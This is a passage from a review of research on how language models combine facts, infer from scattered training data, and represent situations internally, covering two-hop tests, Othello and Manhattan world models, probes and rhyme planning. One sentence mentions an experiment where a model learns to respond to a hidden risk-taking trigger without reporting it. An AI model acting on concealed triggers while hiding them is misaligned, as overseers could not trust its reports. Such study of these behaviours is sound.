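In a typical country question, the model must name the national anthem of the country where a certain university is. The models usually got these right, so they could combine some facts without a shortcut. The overall score is therefore not a good estimate of how often they fail on two-hop questions in general. Yang and colleagues suspect models do better with countries because training texts more often present facts about a country together or already combined.

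Without these precautions, the models would have looked much better. Scores were about three times as high on a similar set of unfiltered questions. For 85% of the questions in an older set about celebrities, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a single public collection.

The training data of commercial models is secret, so the 4.8 billion documents are only a stand-in for it. For OLMo 7B, a small open model, Yang and colleagues could check all the training text. OLMo learned both facts at some point, and was unlikely to be guessing, for 110 questions. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point in training, and for 12 of those it had first learned to answer the two one-step questions. A small model can therefore combine facts that never appeared together in its training, but it rarely does.

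### Invented facts, alone and with real ones

Invented facts give the experimenter more control, as they did in the reversal experiments. In *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on statements about invented people. Some statements gave a person's year of birth, and others said that two people were born in the same year. When the model had to combine the two to work out someone's birth year, it was right 5.0% of the time, the same as guessing among the 20 possible years. With the facts in the prompt, it was right every time. On five other kinds of question, it scored near chance after fine-tuning and between 85% and 100% with the facts in the prompt.

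In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ran a larger version of this test with newer models. They invented 693 groups of facts about marriages and birthplaces. In one group, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born.

The experimenters trained the models on both facts in every group, putting the two facts in separate documents and wording each fact 30 ways. For 450 groups, they also trained the models on the two-hop question, with and without written reasoning, to give them many examples of what such a question requires. They then tested the models on the two-hop questions for the other 243 groups, which they had left out of training.

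All four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, could recall the individual facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the first step. Without written reasoning, their accuracy was no better than chance. The two open models also gave the correct city no higher probability than a city picked at random from the other answers, so, as with the invented celebrities, training had not left even a weak preference for the right answer.

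The order in which the model's layers store the facts doesn't seem to explain the failure. A model must retrieve Hay before it reaches the layers that store where Hay was born, so it can't use the birthplace if those layers come too early. But if facts were stored in random layers, they would be in the right order about half the time, and the model would do far better than it did. Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama 3 to store the marriages in early layers and the birthplaces in later ones, and it still failed.

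Putting the facts about Russ and Hay in the same training document did help, and so did putting them in the prompt. But success with a shared document is weak evidence that the model combines facts, because it could learn to associate Russ directly with Showing. Yang and colleagues had removed questions from their test for this reason.

The most informative test combined invented facts with real ones. The experimenters trained Llama 3 8B on facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked who created her favourite language. To answer correctly, the model also had to know from its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without written reasoning, it correctly answered about 20% of the questions that required both, so it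 combined the facts in very roughly a third of the cases where it could have known both.

Nadia did not exist before the experiment, so no document could have linked her to Odersky. The model must have used both facts, so it had some ability to combine facts it had learned separately. The failure with Russ and Hay therefore can't mean that such models lack this ability altogether. Balesni and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion from tests that use only invented facts, and against mistaking memorised answers for reasoning in tests that use only real ones.

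The paper describes models as succeeding whenever one of the two facts is real, but its tests covered only cases where the invented fact comes first and the real one second. Whether models would succeed with the order reversed is an open question, and there is some reason to think they would not.

### Which facts a model has practised combining

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small models from scratch on artificial facts made of symbols. Every fact appeared in training by itself, and some also appeared as part of two-hop training questions. The models therefore had practice at combining some facts but not others. They then answered new two-hop questions of four kinds:

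| Practised first fact? | Practised second fact? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Eventually perfect, long after the models had memorised the training questions |
| No | Yes | Improved later still |
| Yes | No | Near chance throughout |
| No | No | Near chance throughout |

Only the second fact determined whether the model succeeded. Zhang and colleagues explain this by what the upper layers learn. In a two-hop question about Russ, the lower layers would find Hay, and the upper layers would then have to find where Hay was born. But when the model trains on Hay's birthplace by itself, the lower layers can already find the city, so the upper layers only have to pass it on. The upper layers learn to find the city from Hay only if Hay's birthplace also appears in two-hop questions.

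To test this explanation, they trained the upper layers further on the unpractised facts. They presented each fact in the form that the lower layers would have passed on, and used no two-hop questions. Accuracy rose substantially on the two kinds of question the model had been failing.

This would explain Balesni and colleagues' mixed result. In their test groups, Hay's birthplace appeared only in one-step questions, like an unpractised second fact. Facts about Scala appear in many ordinary texts, some of which probably refer to the language indirectly, so a model would have practised using them. Nadia's preference was unpractised, but it came first, where practice matters less. If the explanation is right, a model that learned an invented fact about Scala would have trouble using it to answer a question about the language that Odersky created.

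Zhang and colleagues also found a design that succeeded on all four kinds of question. It passes the text through the same layers twice, so that the second pass can look up the second fact wherever the model has stored it. But in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) report that a similar design and an ordinary model each correctly answered at most 1.2% of questions with an unpractised bridge in their own artificial world. Zhang and Chen note that such designs can succeed with many more two-hop examples per fact than they used, which may explain the difference.

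Zhang and Chen then built models that feed the bridge into the second pass as an ordinary input word, as a written chain of thought would. When trained only to predict answers, two of the three versions got almost every question right. The results were worse when they trained the models on every word of the text, which is how language models are trained. The best version's accuracy peaked at 78% on average, then fell, ending between 14% and 86% depending on the run. During the decline, the model could still recall both facts but failed at the second step.

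During training, a model can thus learn to combine facts and later lose much of that ability. Someone who tested only the finished model might conclude that it had never learned to combine them. These models are tiny, and their "language" has only a few function words, so the decline may not occur in real language models.

### Two steps in larger models

Latent reasoning can be hard to learn even when all the facts are in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models of up to 8 billion parameters, mostly on a trillion tokens of ordinary text. The test prompt listed three people with their birth years, then three more people, each described only as born in the same year as someone in the first group. The models had to say when one person in the second group was born.

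Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time, and most models scored within five percentage points of that. Only the 8-billion-parameter models with the standard design did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. The same models were right at least 99% of the time when the prompt stated the person's birth year directly, so the difficulty came from having to work out the birth year, not from the format or length of the prompt.

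These models had completed only the first stage of training, without the fine-tuning that chat assistants receive. Hu and colleagues' Llama 2 model, which did far better with facts in context, was larger and had received that fine-tuning. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple examples of such reasoning early in training.

The leading commercial models are much stronger, and by January 2026 they could answer many two-hop questions about real facts without writing out any reasoning. One such question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. He died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A three-hop question asks for the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is the age at which Alexander Pushkin died. He died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod.

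| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Few texts are likely to connect Tesla with radon, so documents that mention both probably don't explain Gemini's results, although nobody searched for such documents as Yang and colleagues had. On four-hop questions, no model did much better than chance. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

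Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so the test used a workaround to make it answer immediately and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that the model sometimes used hidden reasoning, which would make its scores too high.

The figures for Claude and Gemini also depend on the prompt, which counted from 1 to 300 after the question. Without the counting, Gemini's scores fell to 46% and 18%, and Claude's to 17% and 5%. The counting contains no information about Tesla or radon, so it presumably helped by giving the model more computation before it had to answer. Extra computation may also explain some of the benefit of a chain of thought, but it can't be the main reason for the 2024 models, because GPT-4o improved so much when it could write down the bridge.

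Retrieving facts from the weights seems to be a large part of the difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 did somewhat worse than Opus 4 on these questions. But when the prompt contained tables of the relevant facts, and repeated both the tables and the question, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the questions with two or three links and more than 75% of those with four.

### Working out a fact that no document states

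Each fact needed to answer a two-hop question appears in some document. A model might also combine evidence from many documents to learn something that none of them states. Drawing a conclusion from facts that were learned in training and are absent from the prompt is called out-of-context reasoning. This reasoning is inductive when the model has to find what many separate examples have in common.

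In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving Paris, Tokyo, New York, São Paulo and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 short documents per city, each giving the distance or direction between that city and another place. One document might put City 50337 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, somewhere on a large circle around it. Circles around several known cities would cross near Paris, but no document identifies City 50337 as Paris.

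To make the puzzle harder, the experimenters used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't simply name a close neighbour. They also changed each distance by a random amount of up to 200 kilometres, so that it wouldn't match a figure the model had memorised.

After training, they asked what City 50337 was, without giving any distances in the prompt or allowing written reasoning. On average, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time. When asked to pick a common local food from five options, the other four from neighbouring countries, it gave the right answer a probability of 57%, although nothing in the fine-tuning had mentioned food. In the food question, as in the one about Nadia's favourite language, a new name leads to a familiar thing and the answer is a fact about that thing.

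There were four other tasks. The results below are also for GPT-3.5.

| Training examples | What the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs of a named function | Its definition, such as x + 14 | Right for most simple functions, poor for more complex ones |
| Single flips of a biased coin | Whether heads has a probability of 0.7 or 0.8 | Always favoured 0.8, but usually more strongly when that was right |
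| Outputs from a mixture of two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Poor, though better than the baseline |
| Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | The value of each variable | 80% probability for the correct value |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models took. In the coin task, each document contained only one flip, but telling a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90% confidence would take at least 122 flips, so a model could not have worked out the answer from any single document.

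Fine-tuning also worked better than putting the evidence in the prompt, whereas for reverse questions the prompt usually works better. With up to 200 documents in context, GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline on the city questions. But the comparison favours fine-tuning, which used thousands of documents per city. The model also had to answer without a chain of thought, and few people could locate a city from 200 distances without working anything out.

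The failures show how much the result depended on what the model had already learned. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even when the experimenters added distances to nearby places in Turkey. It could distinguish Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. Treutlein and colleagues chose five famous cities for this reason, so the 56% does not estimate how well the model would do with cities in general.

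### Identifying a chatbot from its replies

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested a different kind of inference in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of these replies. They then gave the model a conversation containing such replies, presented as its own, and asked for its name and how it behaved.

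To answer "Pangolin", a model has to recognise that the replies are in German and connect this with a description it has learned. GPT-4o did so at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies. But it also called itself Pangolin 49% of the time with no replies to go on, so the German text explains only part of the 84%. GPT-4o did not reliably identify the other two chatbots, and it was less likely to name Axolotl after seeing replies full of vowels than after seeing none. GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability with any of the three chatbots.

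Imran and colleagues offer two explanations for GPT-4o's success with Pangolin. The model might have inferred the behaviour from the replies and then recalled which chatbot behaves that way, as in a two-hop question. Or training might have linked the name so closely with German that any German text would prompt the model to produce it. They suggest asking which chatbot would *not* have written the replies, because a model relying on simple association would still answer "Pangolin". They did not run this test, and with one success among three chatbots, the simpler explanation, association, is at least as plausible.

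### A single shift inside the model

A simple change inside the model may also explain how it identifies the unnamed city. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated several of these experiments with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The experiments included the city and function tasks, and one in which a model trains on risky or safe choices and must then say which kind it prefers.

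Researchers fine-tuned only a small add-on to one layer of a model and compared how it changed the model's activations, which are long lists of numbers, on different pieces of text. In almost every case, the add-on shifted the activations along the same line, even in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Fine-tuning had in effect trained the add-on to add one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector.

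Wang and colleagues then trained such a vector directly, without the rest of the fine-tuning. For the city task, they added it only where the code name appeared in the text. The model then answered questions about the city about as well as it did after ordinary fine-tuning of that layer, or better. They hypothesize that the model already has a representation of a city such as Tokyo, which it uses to answer questions about Tokyo's country, food and so on, and that training on distances finds a vector that makes the code name activate this representation. The model would then be able to answer the other questions too.

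On this account, training makes many small adjustments and keeps those that make the distances easier to predict, so the model never has to deduce the city's location from the distances. The phrase "connecting the dots" therefore suggests more deliberate reasoning than the experiment requires. The account may also explain why GPT-3.5 mistook Ankara for Istanbul, since training would more easily arrive at a representation the model uses often, such as Istanbul's.

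Even on this account, the shift can only work if different abilities, such as estimating distances and naming local dishes, draw on a shared representation of the city. If the model had learned only which distances follow which names, a change that improved its distance estimates would not be expected to improve its answers about food. The steering vector describes how the model came to apply its existing concept of Tokyo to a new name. The account does weaken the claim that models can work out new things from scattered evidence, since the model already knew about Tokyo.

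The evidence for the hypothesis is incomplete. If the vector simply turned a code name into London, it should resemble the difference between the model's activations for "London" and for the code name. It did not, and repeated training runs produced different vectors. Fine-tuning all the layers also failed almost completely on the city and function tasks, so success on them depended on how Wang and colleagues trained the model. Another task required a model to report that a trigger in the prompt would make it take risks. The model learned to respond to the trigger but not to report it, with or without a steering vector.

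Treutlein and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 could learn functions such as x + 883, which are harder to explain as familiar concepts. The model certainly has representations of addition and of numbers, but it is unlikely to have a ready-made one for x + 883. A stricter test would hide a location in the middle of an ocean, where there is no city for the model to match it to. A model that gave the nearest famous city would be relying on what it had learned before, while one that could estimate the local time and the distance to places not used in training would have learned something new from the documents.

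## Looking inside the model for a representation of the situation

Questions about the hidden city showed what a model could answer after fine-tuning, but researchers had to change the model's activations to get some evidence of how fine-tuning had that effect. Other behavioural tests also show what a model answers without showing how it reaches the answer. Each new question about Ana's box can rule out one shortcut, but nobody can list all the possible shortcuts, so some researchers examine what the model computes before it answers.

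### How a probe and an intervention work

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a given property from a model's activations, the numbers in its layers. To build one for Ana's box, an experimenter would run many passages about boxes through a model, record the numbers in one layer at the end of each passage, and label each recording "empty" or "not empty". A training program would then find the weights that best separate the two groups, and the experimenter would test them on new passages. In a linear probe, the simplest kind, the score is a weighted sum:

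Score for "empty" = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the model's numbers and w₁ to wₙ are the probe's weights. Coda-Forno and colleagues used a linear classifier in this way to compare forward and reverse facts.

A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't represent the box as empty. The numbers also carry information about the words in the passage, and a powerful probe could itself learn that "took out" usually means "empty". Experimenters guard against this by keeping the probe simple and comparing it with the same probe trained on a model with random weights, which has learned nothing.

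Even if the model has worked out the answer, its later layers may not use it. An intervention tests whether they do. The experimenter changes the numbers inside the model so that the probe reads "not empty", lets the model continue, and checks whether its answer changes to match. If the answer stays the same, the model was probably not relying on the information there.

### Beakers of coloured liquid

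Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used probes to look for representations of the situations a text describes. They fine-tuned two models, BART and T5, on two kinds of text. One lists the contents of seven beakers and then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. The other comes from a text-based game in which a player explores rooms and handles objects such as a chest and an old key.

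Both models have a part that processes the whole text at once, so the numbers for a beaker's first mention can reflect what happens to it later. A linear probe predicted each beaker's final contents from those numbers. The table shows how often the probe's predictions about a beaker or game object were all correct.

| Method | Beakers | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 96.9% |
| Probe on a model with random weights | 64.9% | 74.5% |
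| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7% | 74.1% |

Li and colleagues concluded that language models build simple representations of situations from text alone, though their probe got all seven beakers right in only 14.3% of cases.

Kim and Schuster found that most of the probe's success on these beaker puzzles came from beakers that had not changed or ended up empty, where it was right 86.8% of the time. It was right only 3.1% of the time on the remaining cases, which require combining a beaker's starting contents with later instructions. A probe can therefore score well on the puzzles without combining the two, a flaw that Kim and Schuster's box task avoids. The game results had a similar weakness, because a baseline that ignored the player's actions and always gave the most common answer scored 88.5%.

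The original study also intervened on the model, using two versions of the same text, one ending with an instruction to drain the first beaker and the other with an instruction to drain the second. The experimenters copied the numbers for the second beaker from the second version into the first, which should make both beakers empty for the model. T5's next instruction then fitted two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unaltered versions.

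The copied numbers clearly influenced what T5 wrote. But the beaker had always just been drained, so the numbers may have carried little more than the effect of the word "drain". Kim and Schuster suggest repeating the swap with instructions that don't reveal the final state. They also leave open whether the models didn't represent the harder states or the experiment failed to detect them.

### Working out who "he" is

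Many conclusions about a situation depend on facts that aren't in the text. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" is Paul, but if the last word is changed to "available", "he" is George. Readers can work this out because they know that an attempt can fail and that the person being called may be busy. Researchers call such pairs Winograd sentences, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd.

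Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, traced how a model uses the last word to interpret the pronoun. They mainly studied ALBERT, a model that fills in hidden words. They hid the pronoun and compared the probabilities the model gave "Paul" and "George" in its place. The largest ALBERT got both sentences right in 31.5% of 200 pairs. GPT-4 got 51% without written reasoning, but outsiders can't examine its activations.

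The experimenters ran ALBERT on both sentences of a pair, then copied the numbers for one token in one layer from one run into the other. They measured how much this weakened the preference for the right name:

Effect = [P(right name) / P(wrong name)] before the swap ÷ the same ratio after it

If the model gave "Paul" four times the probability of "George" before the swap and half the probability of "George" after it, the effect would be 4 ÷ 0.5, or 8. An effect of 1 means the swap made no difference.

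In the early layers, only swaps at the changed word had a large effect. Swaps at other places, such as the comma or "tried to call", began to matter in the middle layers, and swaps at the two names mattered later still. In the last layer, the hidden pronoun depended on one name more than the other. Of the model's 64 attention heads, which move information between tokens, 23 had a measurable effect.

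In one control, the two sentences differed only by a synonym, such as "available" and "accessible", and the swaps had no significant effect. In another, grammar determined the answer. In "They tried to call George but ... weren't", the verb points to "they", while "wasn't" would point to George. Here the information went more directly from the verb to the pronoun. ALBERT therefore seems to use partly different routes for grammatical clues and clues about the situation.

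The swaps show where the information goes more clearly than what it is. ALBERT might match "successful" with whoever tends to come before it, just as someone who reads only "was tasty" will guess that it describes a pie rather than a boat. Yamakoshi and colleagues raise this possibility, and a further analysis made it look unlikely. They still don't claim to have found a true situation model, since a very rudimentary one might be enough to interpret a pronoun.

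### A game board reconstructed from moves

The situation in a board game can be specified exactly, whereas it is hard to say what a model should represent when it processes a sentence about a phone call. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT model on Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore change squares other than the one recorded in the move list, much as emptying Ben's tin moved the stamp.

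The training data consisted only of lists of moves, with one token for each playable square, and did not describe a board, colours or rules. After training on 20 million random games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. To check whether it had memorised games, the experimenters picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

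A nonlinear probe then classified each square as empty, black or white. At best it was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 25% when applied to a model with random weights. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. A more complex probe might work out some of the board state itself instead of reading it from the model, so the intervention provided the more important evidence.

Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They then counted how many of the model's predicted moves were illegal on the altered board and how many legal moves it failed to predict. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg repeated the experiment with a simpler method and also erased discs.

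| Change to the represented board | Average errors if the activations stay as they were | Average errors after the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, giving a board that play could reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, giving a board that no legal game could reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc, simpler method | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc, simpler method | 2.73 | 0.02 |

After the change, the model played as if the board were different. The result in the second row is the most convincing, because no game in the training data could have contained such a board. The model must have combined its representation of the squares with something like the rules of the game.

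Nanda and colleagues also found out why linear probes had failed. The model represents discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a single weighted sum can't reliably pick out black discs. When the categories were "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was right on up to 99.6% of squares. The experimenters could then change the board by simple addition:

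x′ = x + αd

Here x is the model's list of numbers, d is the list that stands for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at a given square, and α sets the size of the change. The earlier failure shows that a probe can miss information because the experimenter chose the wrong categories.

The model appears to have used both the board and a simpler rule to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it often settled on the right moves before the layer where a probe could read the whole board. A simpler rule may be enough when few empty squares are left. But changes to the board still altered the model's late-game moves as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors.

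*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board when trained on Othello. Othello remains the clearest positive case, since experimenters could read almost the whole board from the model's internal representation and also change that representation. It is also a favourable case, because a list of Othello moves determines the position of every disc, whereas a story leaves out most of what a reader needs to know.

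### A map of Manhattan that does not hold together

A model can make excellent predictions, and a probe can recover the right answers from it, even if it lacks a coherent representation of the whole situation. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on directions for trips through Manhattan, based on real taxi rides. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" and "east". They trained one model on the shortest routes, a second on shortest routes with the street lengths varied to imitate traffic, and a third on random routes.

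The first model found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. Almost every turn the three models predicted followed a real street. A linear probe identified the current intersection correctly at least 91% of the time.

A legal next step can be weak evidence that a model represents the situation, though. Suppose two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A model that picks columns at random, with no information about the grid, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. They used the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which implies that two situations differ exactly when some sequence of steps is possible from one but not from the other.

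The first measure, compression, compares two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, so the same onward routes are open after both. The pair scores 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both routes and 0 if it doesn't.

The second measure, distinction, compares two routes that lead to different situations. Some sequences of turns are possible after the first route but not after the second. Recall is the share of these sequences that the model also accepts only after the first route. Precision takes all the sequences that the model accepts only after the first route and gives the share that are possible only after that route on the real map.

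| Training routes | Probe reads the intersection | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The distinction scores may be unfairly low for the first two models, because their training routes contained few detours and the measure requires them to accept any legal street. This doesn't explain the low compression scores, since the best route from a given point is the same however the driver got there.

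The experimenters also drew the map implied by each model's routes. Even the map from the model trained on random routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. As a control, they took correct routes and added random errors at the rate the model made them. The resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so random errors don't explain the false streets and flyovers.

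It also affected performance. When the experimenters replaced 1% of turns with a random legal turn, the share of trips that the first model completed validly fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 8%. The model trained on random routes still completed 97% of its trips when half the turns were replaced. Its varied training had given it a more useful representation than the other models had, though still not a consistent map.

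Similarly, the Othello model trained on random games did well on both measures, while one trained on championship games did poorly. Random games include positions that good players avoid, which probably makes it harder to predict moves without representing the board.

Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to determine the seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about what else could be true, and its compression score was 0.21. This test examined only the answers of an older model, not its internals, but it shows that the problem isn't limited to small models trained on routes.

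### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) distinguishes an internal model that captures what happens next from one that captures why. In the paper's example, Johannes Kepler could predict the paths of planets from the geometry of their orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained those paths by a force that also applied to many other problems.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked which kind a model learns. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the planets and the sun over time. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

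Their measure, called an inductive bias probe, does not read activations. It tests how a model generalises when it learns a new task from a little data. With Othello, for example, the experimenters assign each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on a small number of labelled games. They then have it label other games and repeat the process with new random labels. Two quantities summarise the results:

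Respecting the state = P(same label | same board)

Distinguishing states = 1 − P(same label | different boards)

A model that relies on the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same board by different moves, and it shouldn't consistently give the same label to games with different boards. Both properties have to be scored, because a model that labels every game 1 would score perfectly on the first. For orbits, where positions and speeds vary continuously, the experimenters compared the model's generalisations with those of a system given the true masses, positions and velocities, and found that the resemblance was poor.

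They then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The predictions were poor. A program that searched for a formula to fit them found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). The same search found Newton's law every time when it was run on predictions from the system that had been given the true values.

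Part of this test may have been unfair. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its path around a much heavier sun hardly does, so the positions contain little information about that mass. The planet's distance from the sun is easy to calculate from the positions, though, and three of the five formulas left it out. This is good evidence that the model did not apply one law of gravity to the new task. The model may still have had a consistent method for predicting orbits, since Kepler's method works without forces.

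The Othello results are harder to reconcile with the earlier interventions. On these measures, a transformer trained to predict Othello moves did no better than one that started the labelling task with random weights. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to draw the board, the drawings often had errors but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. They conclude that such models often recover only enough of the board to find the legal moves.

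Both sets of findings can be true. The interventions show that a model used its internal representation of the board to predict moves, while the labelling task tests whether fine-tuning uses that representation for a different task. In Lampinen and colleagues' codebook experiments, models could likewise use information for one task but not for another.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

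The probes above concern text that a model has already processed. A poet plans the end of a rhyming line before reaching it, but a model could start the line without a plan and look for a rhyme only at the end.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude's second line ended with "rabbit". Before the model wrote the first word of that line, its activations contained patterns associated with "rabbit" and "habit", another possible rhyme.

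When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", although this didn't rhyme. The earlier words of the line changed to suit the new ending, so Claude had used the pattern to plan the line, not only to pick its last word.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a model trained to predict the next word can't prepare for later words. But it only concerns a single word a few steps ahead, not a scene or a plot. A model could plan every rhyme in a long poem and still contradict itself about where a character lives. The researchers also reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so such examples don't show how often Claude plans.

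### Gathering the facts when the question comes

The study closest to the stories about Ana and Ben is by Tang and colleagues (2026), who looked inside ordinary language models as they processed the box task. They asked whether a model keeps a running record of every box, as a reader with a situation model might, or works out the answer only when it reaches the question.

They recorded the activations at the last word of "Box 1 contains the", just before the model answers. One set of linear probes tried to read which box each object was in, and another set tried to read only whether each object was in the box that the question named. For objects mentioned in the text, Code Llama 13B gave these results:

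| What the probe reads | Accuracy | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Which box the object is in | Below 30% | About 12% |
| Whether the object is in the box in question | Nearly 90% | About 50% |

The model had information about the box named in the question but little about the others. It also showed no sign of working through the changes to that box in order as its layers processed the question. Tang and colleagues conclude that once the question names a box, the model gathers the relevant facts from the whole text in parallel.

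The experimenters then studied how a model leaves an object out of its answer after an instruction such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". A probe could detect the removal at both the word "jar" and the box number, and was more accurate at the box number. When they erased this information at the box number, the model still left out the jar, but when they erased it at "jar", the model listed the jar again. So the model used the information at "jar", which the experimenters could not have learned from the probe alone.

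The signal at "jar" marks the object as removed without linking it to a particular box, which explains why the models lost track of a second pill in another box. Erasing the signal made them list the missing object again in 59% to 74% of the failures with the hat and the pills. It worked in only 24% of failures for Code Llama and 50% for Llama 3.1 70B when a removed object had been put back in the text, because the model must then also get the order of events right.

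These results count against the idea that a model updates a representation of the whole situation after every sentence, at least for this task, but they don't rule it out. The first linear probes for Othello missed a representation of the board that the model did have, and these probes could also miss a record of all the boxes if it had a different form. The instructions also name every object they move, so a model can find the answer by searching back through the text. That would be harder with a sentence like "he empties the tin into a bag", which doesn't name the objects being moved.

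The experiments covered three models with published weights: Gemma 2 2B, Code Llama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B. The largest is a capable general-purpose model, but it dates from 2024, and all three answered without a chain of thought. Outside researchers can't repeat the work on the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google because their weights are secret. Those models can also write down the contents of each box as they go, so researchers would learn little about a record kept partly in the text by probing a single answer.

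## What a pass or a failure can show about understanding

Outside researchers can't examine the activations of the strongest models, so claims about what those models understand rest mostly on their answers. But a model can answer correctly without the ability the question is meant to test, or have the ability and still answer incorrectly.

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, the ability to do something, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define both terms so that they also apply to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite having it because of panic.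 Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily make this distinction when a model succeeds but rarely when it fails.

Someone who treats a pass as proof of understanding may rely on a model that passed by using a shortcut, in a case where the shortcut doesn't work. Treating a failure as proof that a model lacks understanding may lead someone to underestimate what it can do. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that people may be more vulnerable to the risks of language models, and less inclined to support regulation, if they believe the popular description of these models as "stochastic parrots" that recombine words without understanding them.

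### Demands unrelated to the ability

Some models fail because of the form of the question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model without fine-tuning may be unable to answer a false-belief question in the required format, yet give the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how task demands affected the performance of 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They checked whether each model gave "Rachelle had bought that chair" a higher probability than "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They also asked the model which sentence was more correct, which required it to interpret a question and answer "1" or "2". The models generally did better on the probability comparison, and the gap tended to be larger in smaller models.

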